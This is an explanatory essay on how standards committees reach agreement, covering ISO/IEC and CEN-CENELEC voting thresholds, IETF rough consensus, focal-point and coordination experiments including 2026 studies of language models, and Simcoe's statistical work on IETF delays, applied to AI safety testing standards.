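ISO and IEC now share one set of procedures, scheduled to take effect on 5 October 2026 (ISO, 2026). Under these rules, a project starts with a vote of the committee's participating national bodies. Two thirds of those voting must approve it, and in a committee as large as SC 42 at least five of the approving members must also name experts to do the work.

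The experts write a working draft. The committee then circulates a draft to its members for at least eight weeks of comment, and repeats this until the chair judges that there is consensus. The rules define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests".

This definition gives the chair a lot of discretion. The committee's leaders decide, case by case, who counts as an important part of the concerned interests. If they find sustained opposition, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but under the rules such opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". The leaders may record the objection and carry on, and the objector may appeal. When the chair is unsure whether there is consensus on a revised draft, a two-thirds vote of the participating members can be enough to move ahead.

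Next comes a 12-week vote in which every national body can take part, including those that have never followed the committee's work. The draft must pass two tests:

- at least two thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour
- no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against

Suppose the participating members vote 21 to 9 in favour of a draft. That is 70 per cent, so the draft passes the test for participating members. If nobody else votes, however, the 9 votes against are 30 per cent of the total, and the draft fails. If 40 other national bodies also vote, 38 in favour and 2 against, the votes against are 11 out of 70, or about 16 per cent, and the draft passes.

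Countries that took no part in the years of drafting can also defeat a draft. If the participating members vote 25 to 5 in favour but 15 of the 40 others vote against, the total against is 20 out of 70, or 29 per cent, which is enough to defeat it. Both sides therefore have a reason to recruit these countries. The same double test governed ISO's disputed vote on Office Open XML, Microsoft's document format.

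When only participating members vote, a standard in practice needs three quarters of the votes rather than two thirds. If all 49 participating members of SC 42 voted and no others did, 13 could block a standard.

Some counting rules favour the draft. Abstentions aren't counted, and neither are negative votes submitted without technical comments. A government that dislikes a standard for political reasons therefore needs a technical objection for its vote to count. A national body also can't make a yes vote conditional on changes. If it finds the draft unacceptable, it must vote no and give its reasons.

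A draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. If the committee makes technical changes, the draft normally goes to a final six-week vote under the same double test, and nobody may make technical changes after that. If the final draft fails, the committee can revise it, cancel the project, or publish the text as a Technical Specification, which has a lower status than a full standard.

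### Weighted votes in Europe

In ISO and IEC, Malta's vote counts as much as Germany's. CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) give large countries more weight. CEN approves a European standard if at least 55 per cent of the votes are in favour and the countries in favour have at least 65 per cent of the combined population of all countries that voted. CENELEC requires a simple majority of votes and 71 per cent of weighted votes. The weights range from 3 for Iceland and Malta to 29 for the five largest members.

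If the European Commission has requested the standard, each organisation counts the votes twice, once for all 34 members and once for only the 29 from the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* explains that the organisations adapted their rules to comply with a 2022 EU regulation. A draft that passes only among the EEA members still becomes a European standard, but one that passes only in the full count goes to the organisation's technical board. If the board can't agree, the EEA members decide by weighted vote.

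For example, suppose that CEN votes on a requested standard and only Germany, Türkiye and the United Kingdom oppose it. The three have about 38 per cent of the members' total population, so the draft fails the full count even though 31 of 34 members support it. But Türkiye and the United Kingdom are outside the EEA. Among the EEA members, only Germany is against, with 18 per cent of the EEA population, so CEN adopts the standard. Germany must apply it, but Türkiye and the United Kingdom need not.

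Large EEA countries keep considerable blocking power. Germany and France together have just over 33 per cent of the EEA members' population, slightly too little to block a draft. With Austria they would have just over 35 per cent, which is enough.

The earlier steps resemble those at ISO and IEC. The committee's chair judges whether there is consensus, and if there is doubt the committee can decide by majority. A 12-week public enquiry with a vote follows, and then an eight-week formal vote. If the enquiry vote was positive and the committee has accepted no technical changes, it may skip the formal vote.

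### Why the IETF doesn't vote

The IETF has participants but no members, so nobody could say who would be entitled to vote. It relies instead on rough consensus, which Resnick (2014) explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*. A working group must consider every technical objection but need not accept them all. The chair can declare rough consensus despite a continuing objection if the chair concludes that the group has understood the objection and has good reasons to proceed.

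Resnick gives an example in which a chair asks, "Is everyone OK with format A?" and several people object. The chair asks the same about format B, even more people object, and the group seems stuck. He suggests asking instead whether anyone *can't live with* format A. People who merely prefer B will then stay quiet, and the chair can ask anyone who objects for a reason. At meetings, the chair may ask each side to hum rather than raise hands, to start the discussion rather than to count supporters.

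Numbers matter little in Resnick's account of rough consensus. A hundred people in favour and five against might not amount to it if the five have found a flaw that nobody has answered, and five in favour and a hundred against might. He rejects deals in which two members drop their objections to each other's proposals, because both problems remain unanswered. He also doesn't count it as consensus when a tired minority gives up, whereas a war of attrition always ends with one side giving up.

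Resnick admits that practice often falls short of the ideal he describes, and that some IETF decisions have become hard to distinguish from votes. According to an earlier IETF document that Farrell and Simcoe quote, the organisation has no effective strategy for dealing with a person who blocks progress without good reason. Simcoe's IETF data also link commercial interests with slower decisions.

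The method depends on distinguishing technical flaws from matters of taste. A group choosing a data format can often do this by building both versions and seeing which one works. AI safety committees also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. An objection that a test would let through one dangerous model in twenty is more than a matter of taste. But no experiment can show whether one in twenty is too many, so a chair who overruled the objection would be making a political decision.

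### What the threshold and the draft do to the result

To see how different voting rules affect a decision, suppose ten national bodies must decide how many days of testing an AI model needs before release, and no rule exists yet. Each body would accept any requirement up to its own limit but prefers no rule to anything stricter. The limits are 5 days, 10 days, 15 days and so on up to 50.

Under unanimity, the strictest rule that can pass is 5 days, because the most reluctant member can veto anything stricter. If no more than a quarter may vote against, as at ISO, the committee can reach 15 days. With a simple majority, it can reach 25. Vetoes therefore keep a new standard close to existing practice. Once a strict standard is in force, any member that likes it can veto an attempt to weaken it.

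These figures are only ceilings. Under the ISO threshold, every requirement from 1 to 15 days would pass, so the result depends on who writes the draft. The author will propose 15 days if they want strict testing and 1 if they want as little as possible. Other members can comment at earlier stages, but at the final vote they can't amend the draft or attach conditions, so they must choose between that text and nothing. The experts who write the draft, and the chair who decides when it is ready, may therefore matter more than several votes. The ISO/IEC rules limit this power modestly. If two participating members reject the leadership's plan for moving a draft forward, the committee must discuss it at a meeting.

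But a low threshold can let a majority adopt a standard that harms the group as a whole. Suppose that six members each gain 1 from a standard and four each lose 3. A simple majority adopts it, although the group loses 6 overall. A two-thirds rule would stop it. Goerke and Holler model two groups of buyers who prefer different standards. In their model, getting the efficient standard requires a supermajority, meaning a threshold above one half.

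Spulber (2016), in *Standard Setting Organizations and Standard Essential Patents*, is more optimistic. In his model, members vote on a standard and then do business with each other. Groups with many members have more votes, while groups with few members have more bargaining power in the market. These advantages offset each other because market prices pass some of the gains from a good standard to those who might otherwise have opposed it. Members therefore choose the efficient standard under a wide range of voting rules. Where firms in the same line of business disagree, a majority of them still supports it.

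Spulber, who acknowledges research support from the chip company Qualcomm, adds that final consumers need not take part for the result to be efficient. This conclusion doesn't carry over easily to AI safety, because market prices can compensate a supplier that sells to the winning side but not somebody who never bought the product and suffers when it fails. Such people need a seat on the committee more than Spulber's model implies.

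Voting thresholds also affect whether members obey the result. The economists Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli studied international organisations in which no outside authority can make a country comply. A country that loses a majority vote will comply only if it values the organisation's future decisions enough. Unanimity avoids this problem because no decision can pass over a member's objection. Farrell and Simcoe summarise the finding as showing that unanimity may be the best rule that members will follow without outside enforcement.

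Suppose that a country loses 4 units of benefit today if it obeys a decision it voted against. Staying in an organisation that decides by majority brings it an average of 1 unit more per year, starting next year, than it would get if every decision required unanimity. If a year's delay reduces the value of a benefit by 10 per cent, those future gains are worth 9 today, and the country complies. If a year's delay reduces it by 30 per cent, they are worth about 2.3, and the country ignores the vote. It breaks even at 20 per cent. Majority voting therefore suits organisations whose members expect to need each other for a long time, or whose decisions someone else enforces.

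### How a decision comes to bind

A vote only approves a text. Something else has to oblige people to follow it, and there are several ways to do this.

When CEN or CENELEC adopts a European standard, its national members must publish or endorse an identical national standard, normally within six months, and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. They also must not publish a rival standard while the European one is being developed. ISO's members have no such duty. The European rule prevents an outvoted country from keeping a conflicting standard, but it binds only the standards organisations, not companies.

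Lawmakers can go further by referring to a standard in legislation, as the EU does with harmonised standards. The European Union (2012) asks lawmakers, in its standardisation regulation, to define a law's essential requirements precisely so that standards organisations don't misinterpret them. When lawmakers are vague, the committee ends up making policy. International standards also have a special status under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, if the process behind them meets principles such as openness and impartiality.

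Contracts can bind companies without government regulation. Simcoe describes how Bluetooth requires every certified manufacturer to license its relevant patents to the others for free. The HDMI consortium, which controls a standard for video cables, charges manufacturers $0.15 per unit, or $0.05 if they display its logo. Contracts work best when the buyer is large or the owner of the standard has something to withhold, such as a patent licence or a trusted logo. Nobody needs a licence to run a safety test, so most of the pressure on AI companies would have to come from buyers.

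The first country to join a treaty, or the first company to make a pledge, may end up the only one bound by a burdensome rule. Treaties therefore often include an entry-into-force threshold, so that the obligations begin only after a set number of countries have ratified. Companies can do the same by promising to follow a rule if enough of their rivals make the same promise.

Suppose that six developers could each run a careful test at a cost of 3, and that each developer that tests makes all six better off by 1. A developer that tests alone loses 2. If all six test, each gains 3, but any one of them could gain 5 by not testing while the others do, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that each is offered a binding pledge to test that takes effect only if all six sign. If the other five sign, a developer gains 3 by signing and nothing by refusing, because its refusal cancels the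 pledge for everyone. Signing also carries no risk, since a developer that signs doesn't have to test if any other refuses.

The weakness of this design is that any single developer can stop it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force because some of the 44 named countries that must ratify it have not done so.

A lower threshold is easier to reach but changes the bargaining. If the pledge takes effect with four signatures, each of the four gains 1, while the two that stay out gain 4. Every developer would then prefer to be one of the two, and they may all wait for the others to sign first. This replaces the prisoner's dilemma with another war of attrition. Whatever the threshold, it secures only the signatures and doesn't ensure careful testing afterwards.

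## Laboratory experiments on focal points and agreement

Developers who are each waiting for another to sign could end the standoff sooner if they all expected the same outcome. Experimenters test whether a focal point can create that expectation by rewarding people for making the same choice as a partner they can't talk to, and counting how often the choices match.

### Matching a stranger

In an informal questionnaire in the 1950s, Schelling asked people where in New York they would go to meet someone if the two had not agreed on a place. Many of the students who replied chose the information desk at Grand Central Station, as Schelling recalled in an interview with Region Focus (2005). According to the American Economic Association, many would have gone there at noon. Schelling attributed the choice of station to the habits of male students at the time. People with other habits might have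 chosen somewhere else, so an option that is obvious to one group may not be obvious to another.

Thomas Schelling asked 42 people to name heads or tails and try to match a partner, and 36 chose heads. Two people drawn from the 42 would match about three quarters of the time, compared with half if everyone chose at random.

Schelling also asked questions in which the players' interests conflicted. In one, player A won more if both chose heads, and player B won more if both chose tails. The online discussion *anchoring for coordination* reports that 16 of 22 people in A's position chose heads, as did 15 of 22 in B's. Most Bs accepted the obvious answer even though it favoured A. But these choices would produce a match only 58 per cent of the time, so the conflict may have made coordination harder.

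In another question, three players, each assigned a letter, had to write A, B and C in the same order. The player whose letter came first would win $4, the next $2 and the last $1. Alphabetical order was chosen by 9 of the 12 players assigned A, 10 of the 12 assigned B and 14 of the 16 assigned C, although it left C with the least.

Schelling's questions could not show whether people match because they try to or because they happen to like the same things. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested this by comparing two groups. One group answered freely, while the other tried to give the same answer as an unknown partner. The percentages reproduced in Geurts's (2015) lecture slides are consistent with groups of 88 and 90 people.

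| Task | Most common answer when choosing freely | Most common answer when trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| Name any flower | Rose, 35% | Rose, 67% |
| Write down any year | 1971, 8% | 1990, 61% |
| Write down any colour | Blue, 39% | Red, 59% |
| Write down any positive number | 7, 11% | 1, 40% |

People who were trying to match did not just name their own favourite. More people liked blue than red, but red was the better choice for matching. The difference was largest when people chose a year. Two people choosing freely would both write 1971 less than 1 per cent of the time, while two people trying to match would both write 1990 about 37 per cent of the time. Nobody told them to choose 1990, which was probably the year of the experiment. Similarly, a company's favourite safety test may differ from the one it expects everyone to adopt.

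### How ten cents can spoil an obvious answer

In all of Mehta and colleagues' tasks, the players cared only about matching. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested what happens when the two players want to match but prefer different matches.

Crawford and colleagues first asked people in Chicago to imagine meeting a partner at either the Sears Tower, then a world-famous skyscraper, or the little-known AT&T Building across the street. If both went to the same building, each would receive an imaginary $100. Of 60 people, 90 per cent chose the Sears Tower, so two of them paired at random would meet 82 per cent of the time. The researchers then raised one player's prize to $101 at the Sears Tower and the other's to $101 at the AT&T Building. Only about 60 per cent of 99 people chose the Sears Tower, and the expected rate of meeting fell to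 52 per cent. When the difference in prizes was $10, the rate was 50 per cent, the same as by chance.

In a second experiment, students chose X or Y for real money, knowing only that their partner was an anonymous classmate. If their choices differed, neither was paid. The last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly drawn player 1 and player 2 would make the same choice.

| Both choose X: player 1, player 2 | Both choose Y: player 1, player 2 | Player 1s choosing X | Player 2s choosing X | Expected matches |
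|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $5 | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5, $5.10 | $5.10, $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5, $10 | $10, $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

Players failed to coordinate more often when the payoff difference was ten cents than when it was five dollars. With a ten-cent difference, most players chose the option their partner preferred, so pairs often failed to match because both players gave way. Once the difference reached a dollar or more, the failures came from most players insisting on their own favourite.

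Crawford (2008), in *Modeling Behavior in Novel Strategic Situations via Level-k Thinking*, explains the reversal by supposing that people reason only a step or two ahead. Someone who reasons one step ahead might expect the partner to choose the partner's own favourite 52 per cent of the time. If player 1's partner favours X, and matching on X pays player 1 $5, then choosing X is worth 0.52 × $5, or $2.60, to player 1. If matching on Y pays $5.10, choosing Y is worth 0.48 × $5.10, or about $2.45, so player 1 chooses X. If it pays $6, choosing Y is worth $2.88, so player 1 chooses Y. Player 2 makes the same calculation with X and Y swapped, so two such players always fail to match. People who reason two steps ahead expect this and make the opposite choice.

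If 70 per cent of players reason one step ahead and 30 per cent reason two, the predictions fall within about 10 percentage points of the results in every unequal game. However, the explanation works only if the value assumed to be 52 per cent is actually between 50.5 and 54.5 per cent, and nobody could have been confident of that beforehand.

van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, looked for more direct evidence of how people reason. They put 142 students at Mannheim and Heidelberg into teams of two and had each student write to a teammate, recommending a choice and explaining it. The opposing teams could not communicate. With equal payoffs, the recommendations would have matched 93 per cent of the time. With unequal payoffs the rate was about 50 per cent, whether the difference was small or large. Unlike Crawford's players, these students did not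 tend to give way when little was at stake. Slightly more than half favoured their own team in each unequal game.

The messages suggest why X was a weaker focal point when payoffs differed. Research assistants coded what each student assumed about the other side's instincts, leaving out messages that contained no such reasoning. With equal payoffs, 48 of 56 messages started from the idea that people are drawn to X. With the smallest difference in payoff, only 9 of 92 did, and 70 started from the idea that people want the larger payoff. One student wrote that a team could afford to give in over four cents, but expected the other team to think so too and therefore recommended insisting.

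In Farrell and Simcoe's model, almost any way of choosing a rule works when each side gains almost nothing extra from getting its own favourite. That seems right if the sides hold a meeting or agree to toss a coin, but these experiments show that relying on a focal point without talking can fail even when the extra gain is 2 per cent of the payoff.

### When a neutral option helps

X and Y each favoured one of the players. Alder and Birch also have the government institute's exercises, which belong to neither of them. In *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) studied games with three matching outcomes, two of which were mirror images. Players were more likely to look for the option that was best for both of them together when it also gave more equal payoffs than the others, and less likely when both would have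 earned more from either of the other two.

Suppose the institute's exercises would give each developer a payoff of 8, while either developer's own test would give that developer 10 and the other 7. The equal split gives each a reason to expect the other to choose the exercises. If the exercises gave each only 6, both would do better with either developer's test, and the exercises' neutrality would attract them less.

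An option can also attract fewer players because another one stands out in a different way. In a game with three slices of a pie, all worth the same, Crawford's players would have matched 89 per cent of the time, mostly by choosing the slice with a different colour and position. When van Elten and Penczynski repeated the game, they marked each slice with a symbol, including a dollar sign on one. The odd slice attracted 78 students and the slice with the dollar sign 53, and the match rate was 44 per cent. Few students mentioned money in their messages, so the meaning of the dollar sign probably doesn't explain much of the difference.

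### What changes when people can talk

Negotiators usually talk, and they can divide gains in more than two ways. Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Tsutsui studied this with a task in which two players sit on opposite sides of a board and claim valuable discs. If both claim the same disc, neither earns anything. A disc's position doesn't affect its value, but it suggests the obvious rule that each player takes the discs on their own side.

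*Focal Points and Payoff Information* accepts that labels work very well when every matching outcome pays the same, but its experimental results for unequal payoffs are less discouraging than Crawford's. According to van Elten and Penczynski, the layout of the board influenced how often silent players coordinated, even in games much like the choice between X and Y.

In *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (2014), the same four economists let players negotiate openly until a deadline. Most pairs agreed on a division that wasted nothing and was as equal as possible, even when the positions of the discs suggested a different one. When two divisions did this equally well, players often used the positions to break the tie. Alder's exam (10, 7) and Birch's trials (7, 10) are tied in this sense, so salience could still determine who gets 10.

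Agreement also depends on who is allowed to speak. Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1989) studied a battle of the sexes game in which a match gave one player 600 points and the other 200. If players chose at random with the equilibrium probabilities, they would match 37.5 per cent of the time. Without messages, players in the experiment matched less than half the time. When one player could announce a choice in advance, the rate rose to about 95 per cent, even though the announcement was not binding. The listener could get 200 by following the announcement or nothing by resisting it, so the speaker nearly always got 600.

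When both players sent messages simultaneously, they matched only about 55 per cent of the time. Two players who each announce their own favourite learn very little. Three rounds of messages raised the rate to about 63 per cent. A developer that publishes its test before anyone else has some of the one-way speaker's advantage. Developers that all publish their own tests in the same month are closer to the players who sent simultaneous messages.

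### An announcement from outside

A third party can prevent this clash by sending a message that both players hear and that favours one outcome. McAdams and Nadler found that such messages tend to produce the outcome they highlight in a hawk-dove game, where each player either insists or gives way. A player does best by insisting while the other gives way, and both get their worst result if both insist. The game has two equilibria, each with one player insisting and the other giving way.

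The players faced no penalty for ignoring a message, and one of them always preferred the other outcome. The finding therefore supports McAdams's theory more strongly than success would in a game like driving on the right, where everyone is happy to follow any clear announcement. It doesn't carry over to a prisoner's dilemma, where an announcement alone can't make cooperation a player's best reply.

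### Where a group starts

Most of these games involve a single choice. When people play repeatedly, they can learn what others do, but they may settle on one outcome even though they would all prefer another.

Crawford describes an experiment by Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio (1997) in which each player in a group of seven repeatedly chose a number from 1 to 14. Each player's payoff depended on their own number and on the group's median, which the experimenters announced after every round. If everyone chose 3, each earned 60 per round, and nobody could earn more by changing only their own number. If everyone chose 12, each earned 112, and again nobody could earn more by changing only their own number.

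The starting point mattered because of the payoffs around the middle. If the median was 7, the most profitable choice was 5, which moved the group down towards 3. If the median was 8, the most profitable choice was 10, which moved it up towards 12. Groups almost always ended at the outcome their first choices pointed to. Some groups earned little more than half of what they could have, even though the players had no conflict of interest.

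The result suggests that early practice can establish a standard long before anyone formally adopts it. If most developers start with short, cheap tests, each may be at a disadvantage if it alone uses a more demanding test, even though all of them would prefer the stricter standard. Unlike these players, who saw only the median, real developers can at least discuss the problem.

### A known danger line

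*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment, designed with climate change in mind, on agreeing how much to contribute rather than which option to choose. Players in groups of ten could each contribute up to 20 chips to prevent a disaster that would cost every player €15. Ten of a player's chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed also returned €0.05 to each member of the group. The players could make proposals and pledges first, but these were not binding.

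When the players knew that 150 chips would prevent the disaster, they had an obvious target of 15 chips each, at a cost of €6. If the other nine contributed their share, a player who gave nothing would save €6 but lose €15. Keeping the agreement was therefore in each player's own interest. The known threshold turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, and groups usually contributed enough to avoid the disaster.

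In another version, the players knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Within that range, each additional chip cut the risk of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the contributor, plus the €0.05 return. An expensive chip cost €1, so no player had a selfish reason to add one, although it was worth €2 to the group. Cooperation collapsed, and groups fell far short of what they needed. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect.

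Less uncertainty does less harm. With these payoffs, an expensive chip pays for itself if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. In a follow-up experiment published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg found a similar dividing line. Groups often succeeded when the range was narrow and were almost certain to fail when it was wide.

For AI, nobody knows the level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous with anything close to that precision. A compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a rule applies, is a definite number, but it marks where a legal duty begins, and crossing it doesn't itself cause a disaster. It can help developers agree on who must test, but it doesn't give them the strong private motive that Barrett and Dannenberg's players had.

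### Do language models find the same answers obvious?

Several experiments from 2026 replaced human participants with language models. They help show whether salience depends on something only people share, and they would matter more directly if companies started using AI agents in negotiations.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier experimenters had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They asked each question 90 times, shuffling the answers to limit order effects. Their score is the chance that two respondents agree, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1. With five options, a 60 per cent chance of agreement scores 3.

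The models agreed with each other more than people did when told only to pick an answer. When told to coordinate, they did about as well as the people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than those in Nottingham, where more of the obvious answers depended on culture. People there used several kinds of cue, while the models tended to pick options in the middle of a range. More reasoning didn't reliably help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often produced a long argument and then picked the first option on the list. But asking the models for the answer most culturally relevant to humans raised their agreement to the human level or above.

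The models seem to have learned a good deal from their training about which answers people find salient, but they don't always use this knowledge unprompted. High agreement among models also doesn't prove that they agree with people, since two copies of a model can match perfectly on an answer that no person would choose.

Aharon and colleagues also had two models play a version of the disc game against choices that students had made earlier. In this version, the players had to assign each disc to the same person, and both paid a penalty if they disagreed. Without special instructions, both models earned 28.5 on average, but the larger model's human partners earned 32.0 and the smaller model's only 18.8.

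AI models, like people, seem to find it harder to coordinate when their preferences conflict. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on invented high-stakes scenarios based on standard games. The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 80 per cent of the time in coordination games, but only 47 per cent in the battle of the sexes, roughly what random choice would achieve. Scores for individual models in the battle of the sexes ranged from 23 to 68 per cent. Of the five interventions tested across the benchmark, mediation helped most, which fits the evidence on announcements from outside.

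Models that coordinate well do not necessarily cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 25 models from seven developers through 38 games. All the models had coordination rates between 62 and 85 per cent, but their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in one-round games. Cooperation also changed sharply between model generations, rising from 8 to 57 per cent in Google's models and falling from 50 to 1.5 per cent in OpenAI's small models. A company that relies on an agent's past cooperation may therefore find that the agent behaves very differently after an upgrade.

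### From a five-dollar game to a standards committee

These experiments involve small sums, but larger ones might not help players coordinate when their payoffs differ. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that higher stakes led players to coordinate on the salient label more often when payoffs were equal, but made no difference when payoffs were unequal. Still, no laboratory can match the stakes of a test that may delay a product worth billions, and a company facing such a test may put far more effort than a laboratory player into changing what others expect.

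The short list of options is a more serious limitation. A player in the X-Y game could not propose half of X and half of Y, or accept X this year in return for Y next year. Committees constantly make such compromises by combining drafts, adding exceptions and postponing the hardest clause to a later edition. These compromises can lead to an agreement that players who could not talk would have missed, but they also give each side more to argue about.

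The subjects also had no one to answer to, whereas a delegate who privately thinks the rival draft is the obvious compromise may still need approval from a national body, an employer and the employer's lawyers. The lawyers may object to one word in a draft that everyone else finds natural. Most of the games also paid nothing for a mismatch, so every player wanted some agreement, and none was in the position of a developer that would rather have no rule.

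An experiment lasts an hour or two, while a committee may work on one text for years. In that time, delegates learn what the others will accept, and some delegates are replaced. New test results or an accident may change which option looks obvious. The extra time could help a better but less obvious proposal, or it could let the best-funded participant make its own draft familiar to everyone. We can't learn which happens more often from experiments on single choices between strangers.

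## Statistical studies of standards bodies

The IETF keeps records of its committees' work, including successive drafts and working groups' emails debating them. The economist Timothy Simcoe used these records to study why internet standards were taking longer to finish. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2012) links the slowdown between 1993 and 2003 to distributional conflict, meaning disagreement over who gains most from the common rule. An earlier draft, Simcoe (2010), gives the model and estimates in detail.

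### Bargaining with concessions

Simcoe's model, unlike a war of attrition, lets committee members improve their proposals and offer each other concessions. In each round, every member tries to improve its proposal, and the member with the best one puts it to the others, perhaps with a concession such as a cheaper patent licence or a technical change they want. If anyone refuses, they must all do another round of committee work and try again.

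How long it takes to reach agreement depends partly on how much more participants gain if their own proposal is adopted, and on how well concessions compensate the losers. A concession works like cash if the loser gains as much as the winner gives up. Many concessions give the loser less than the winner gives up, for example because a compromise makes the design clumsier.

Suppose that two developers, Alder and Birch, produce new versions of their tests every month, and that the better version is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 10. Each developer gains the score of the test they adopt, minus 0.2 for each month of committee work. If neither cares whose test they adopt, they should accept the first one that scores at least 8. This takes five months on average, but both would expect to gain less by accepting a lower score sooner.

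If the winner gains an extra 3 and concessions are impossible, Birch will reject a test of Alder's that scores 8.5, because Birch may have the better test next month and collect the 3 itself. Each developer now holds out for a score of at least 9, and agreement takes ten months on average. The chosen test is half a point better, but each developer has spent an extra 1 on committee work.

If concessions work like cash, Alder can offer Birch a concession worth 1.5 to accept a test that scores 8. The average wait then returns to five months, and each developer's expected payoff rises from 9 to 9.5. Delay is therefore excessive only when members gain privately from winning and concessions compensate the losers poorly.

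### Ten years of internet proposals

The IETF of the 1990s was a good place to test this model because companies joined it quickly. *Delay and de jure standardization* (Simcoe 2006) reports that 21 people attended the first IETF meeting in 1986, and that by 2001 meetings regularly drew more than 2,000. Private-sector participants made up about half of attendees in 1993 and over 80 per cent by 2001. Microsoft and AOL, which were competing in instant messaging, both brought proposals to the same working group.

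Simcoe's data cover 2,601 proposals that working groups received between 1993 and 2003 and that were revised at least once. Of these, 1,053 became standards, after an average of 774 days. Another 553 became documents that were not standards, after an average of 595 days, and most of the rest expired.

Simcoe measured conflict by the percentage of organisations with commercial email addresses on each working group's discussion list in the year before a proposal arrived. He nicknamed this the "suit-to-beard ratio". He reasoned that companies take part when a technology is close to market, and by then they have products and plans to protect.

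Companies may be drawn to complicated technologies that take longer anyway, so simply comparing committees with many and few companies could mislead. Simcoe therefore used the non-standards documents, which include experimental ideas and advice on putting a standard into practice, as a comparison group. They go through the same publication process as standards, often in the same working group, so a slow chair or a difficult technology should delay both. But the IETF doesn't endorse them, and nobody has to redesign a product to match them, so companies have much less reason to fight over them. If conflict causes delay, standards should fall further behind these documents as the share of companies rises.

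Simcoe found that each additional percentage point of private-sector participation was associated with a gap 7.8 days wider, give or take just under four days. The 30-point rise in participation during the 1990s therefore corresponds to a widening of about eight months.

Proposals by academic and non-profit authors also took longer, by three to six months in Simcoe's estimate. Simcoe suggests that these authors have less to offer in a compromise. A large company can license patents in return for support or give way in one committee to gain something in another, but a university researcher who works on a single standard can't. Academic and non-profit authors may also be less willing to compromise. This result is consistent with the finding about companies, because the 7.8 days relate to the other participants rather than to who wrote the proposal.

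### How firm the eight months are

Simcoe repeated the analysis in several ways. The table gives the additional delay for standards, compared with non-standards except in the last row.

| Method | Extra days per percentage point of private-sector participation | Extra days for academic or non-profit authors |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison (773 standards, 393 other documents) | 7.8 | 156 |
| Only documents with similar characteristics (662 and 290) | 6.8 | 154 |
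| Only differences within the same working group | 5.4 | 92 |
| Adjusted for proposals that changed category | 12.3 | 264 |
| Standards alone, without the comparison group | 4.2 | 87 |

The effect of private-sector participation is statistically significant in every row, but chance could explain the figures of 92 and 264 days for academic and non-profit authorship.

The comparison group of non-standards documents may include proposals whose authors sought endorsement but gave up after fierce opposition. One protocol went through 48 revisions as an intended standard before the IETF published it as information only. Counting such proposals as non-standards hides some of the conflict over standards. To adjust for these changes of category, Simcoe inferred what authors originally wanted from how often their first draft used formal words of obligation, such as "MUST". The adjustment raised the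 estimate to 12.3 days but made it much less precise.

The eight-month estimate depends heavily on the comparison group. In the main comparison, each additional percentage point of private-sector participation was associated with 4.5 more days for standards and 3.3 fewer for the other documents, a difference of 7.8 days. This estimate is right if standards, like the other documents, would have become quicker had there been nothing to fight about. If that assumption is doubtful, the estimate from standards alone is preferable, and it implies a delay of about four months.

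The IETF also slowed down for reasons other than conflict. The average time to finish a standard rose by 49 days with each year of submission. The average for non-standards documents, which gave companies little reason to fight, rose by 31 days, more than half as much.

The slowdown continued after Simcoe's data ended. Perkins (2024) reports that the median time to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2022, while documents stayed about the same length. Perkins suggests that growing technical complexity or the natural ageing of the internet may be the cause. Companies already accounted for over 80 per cent of participants in 2001, so their share could have risen by less than 20 points. Even at 12 days a point, Simcoe's estimate for the latest proposals in his data, such a rise would explain less than 240 of the additional 701 days.

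Other results support the model less clearly. Simcoe also measured conflict by the patents held by organisations with proposals before each working group, but this measure had no clear effect on the gap between standards and other documents. The model also predicts that conflict does more damage where concessions are difficult. The evidence supports this for authors from non-profit organisations but not for academics.

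Where the delays occurred is more persuasive. Among standards alone, each additional percentage point of private-sector participation was associated with about nine more days of delay for applications, such as messaging, and no clear delay for routing, which moves data across the network. The IETF had settled many of the basic protocols before most companies arrived, while the applications were new and threatened products that companies already sold. The difference between applications and routing is weaker when Simcoe includes the comparison group.

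Delay might be worth accepting if it produced better standards. Simcoe found that later documents cited slow standards more often than quick ones, but important standards may attract both more arguments and more citations. Long reviews can also discourage authors. *Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2025) models IETF authors as learning from each round of revision whether their idea is worth pursuing. The working-paper version estimated that 60 per cent of proposals were good enough to publish but that only a third of those survived review.

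### Whose proposals succeed

These studies measure how long agreement takes, but not whose version the committee adopts. That depends partly on the choice of committee. In *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005) compared the rules of standards bodies and found a pattern consistent with Lerner and Tirole's model of forum shopping, in which trusted companies can use friendlier bodies. Bodies friendlier to sponsors demanded fewer concessions from them and tended to receive higher-quality standards.

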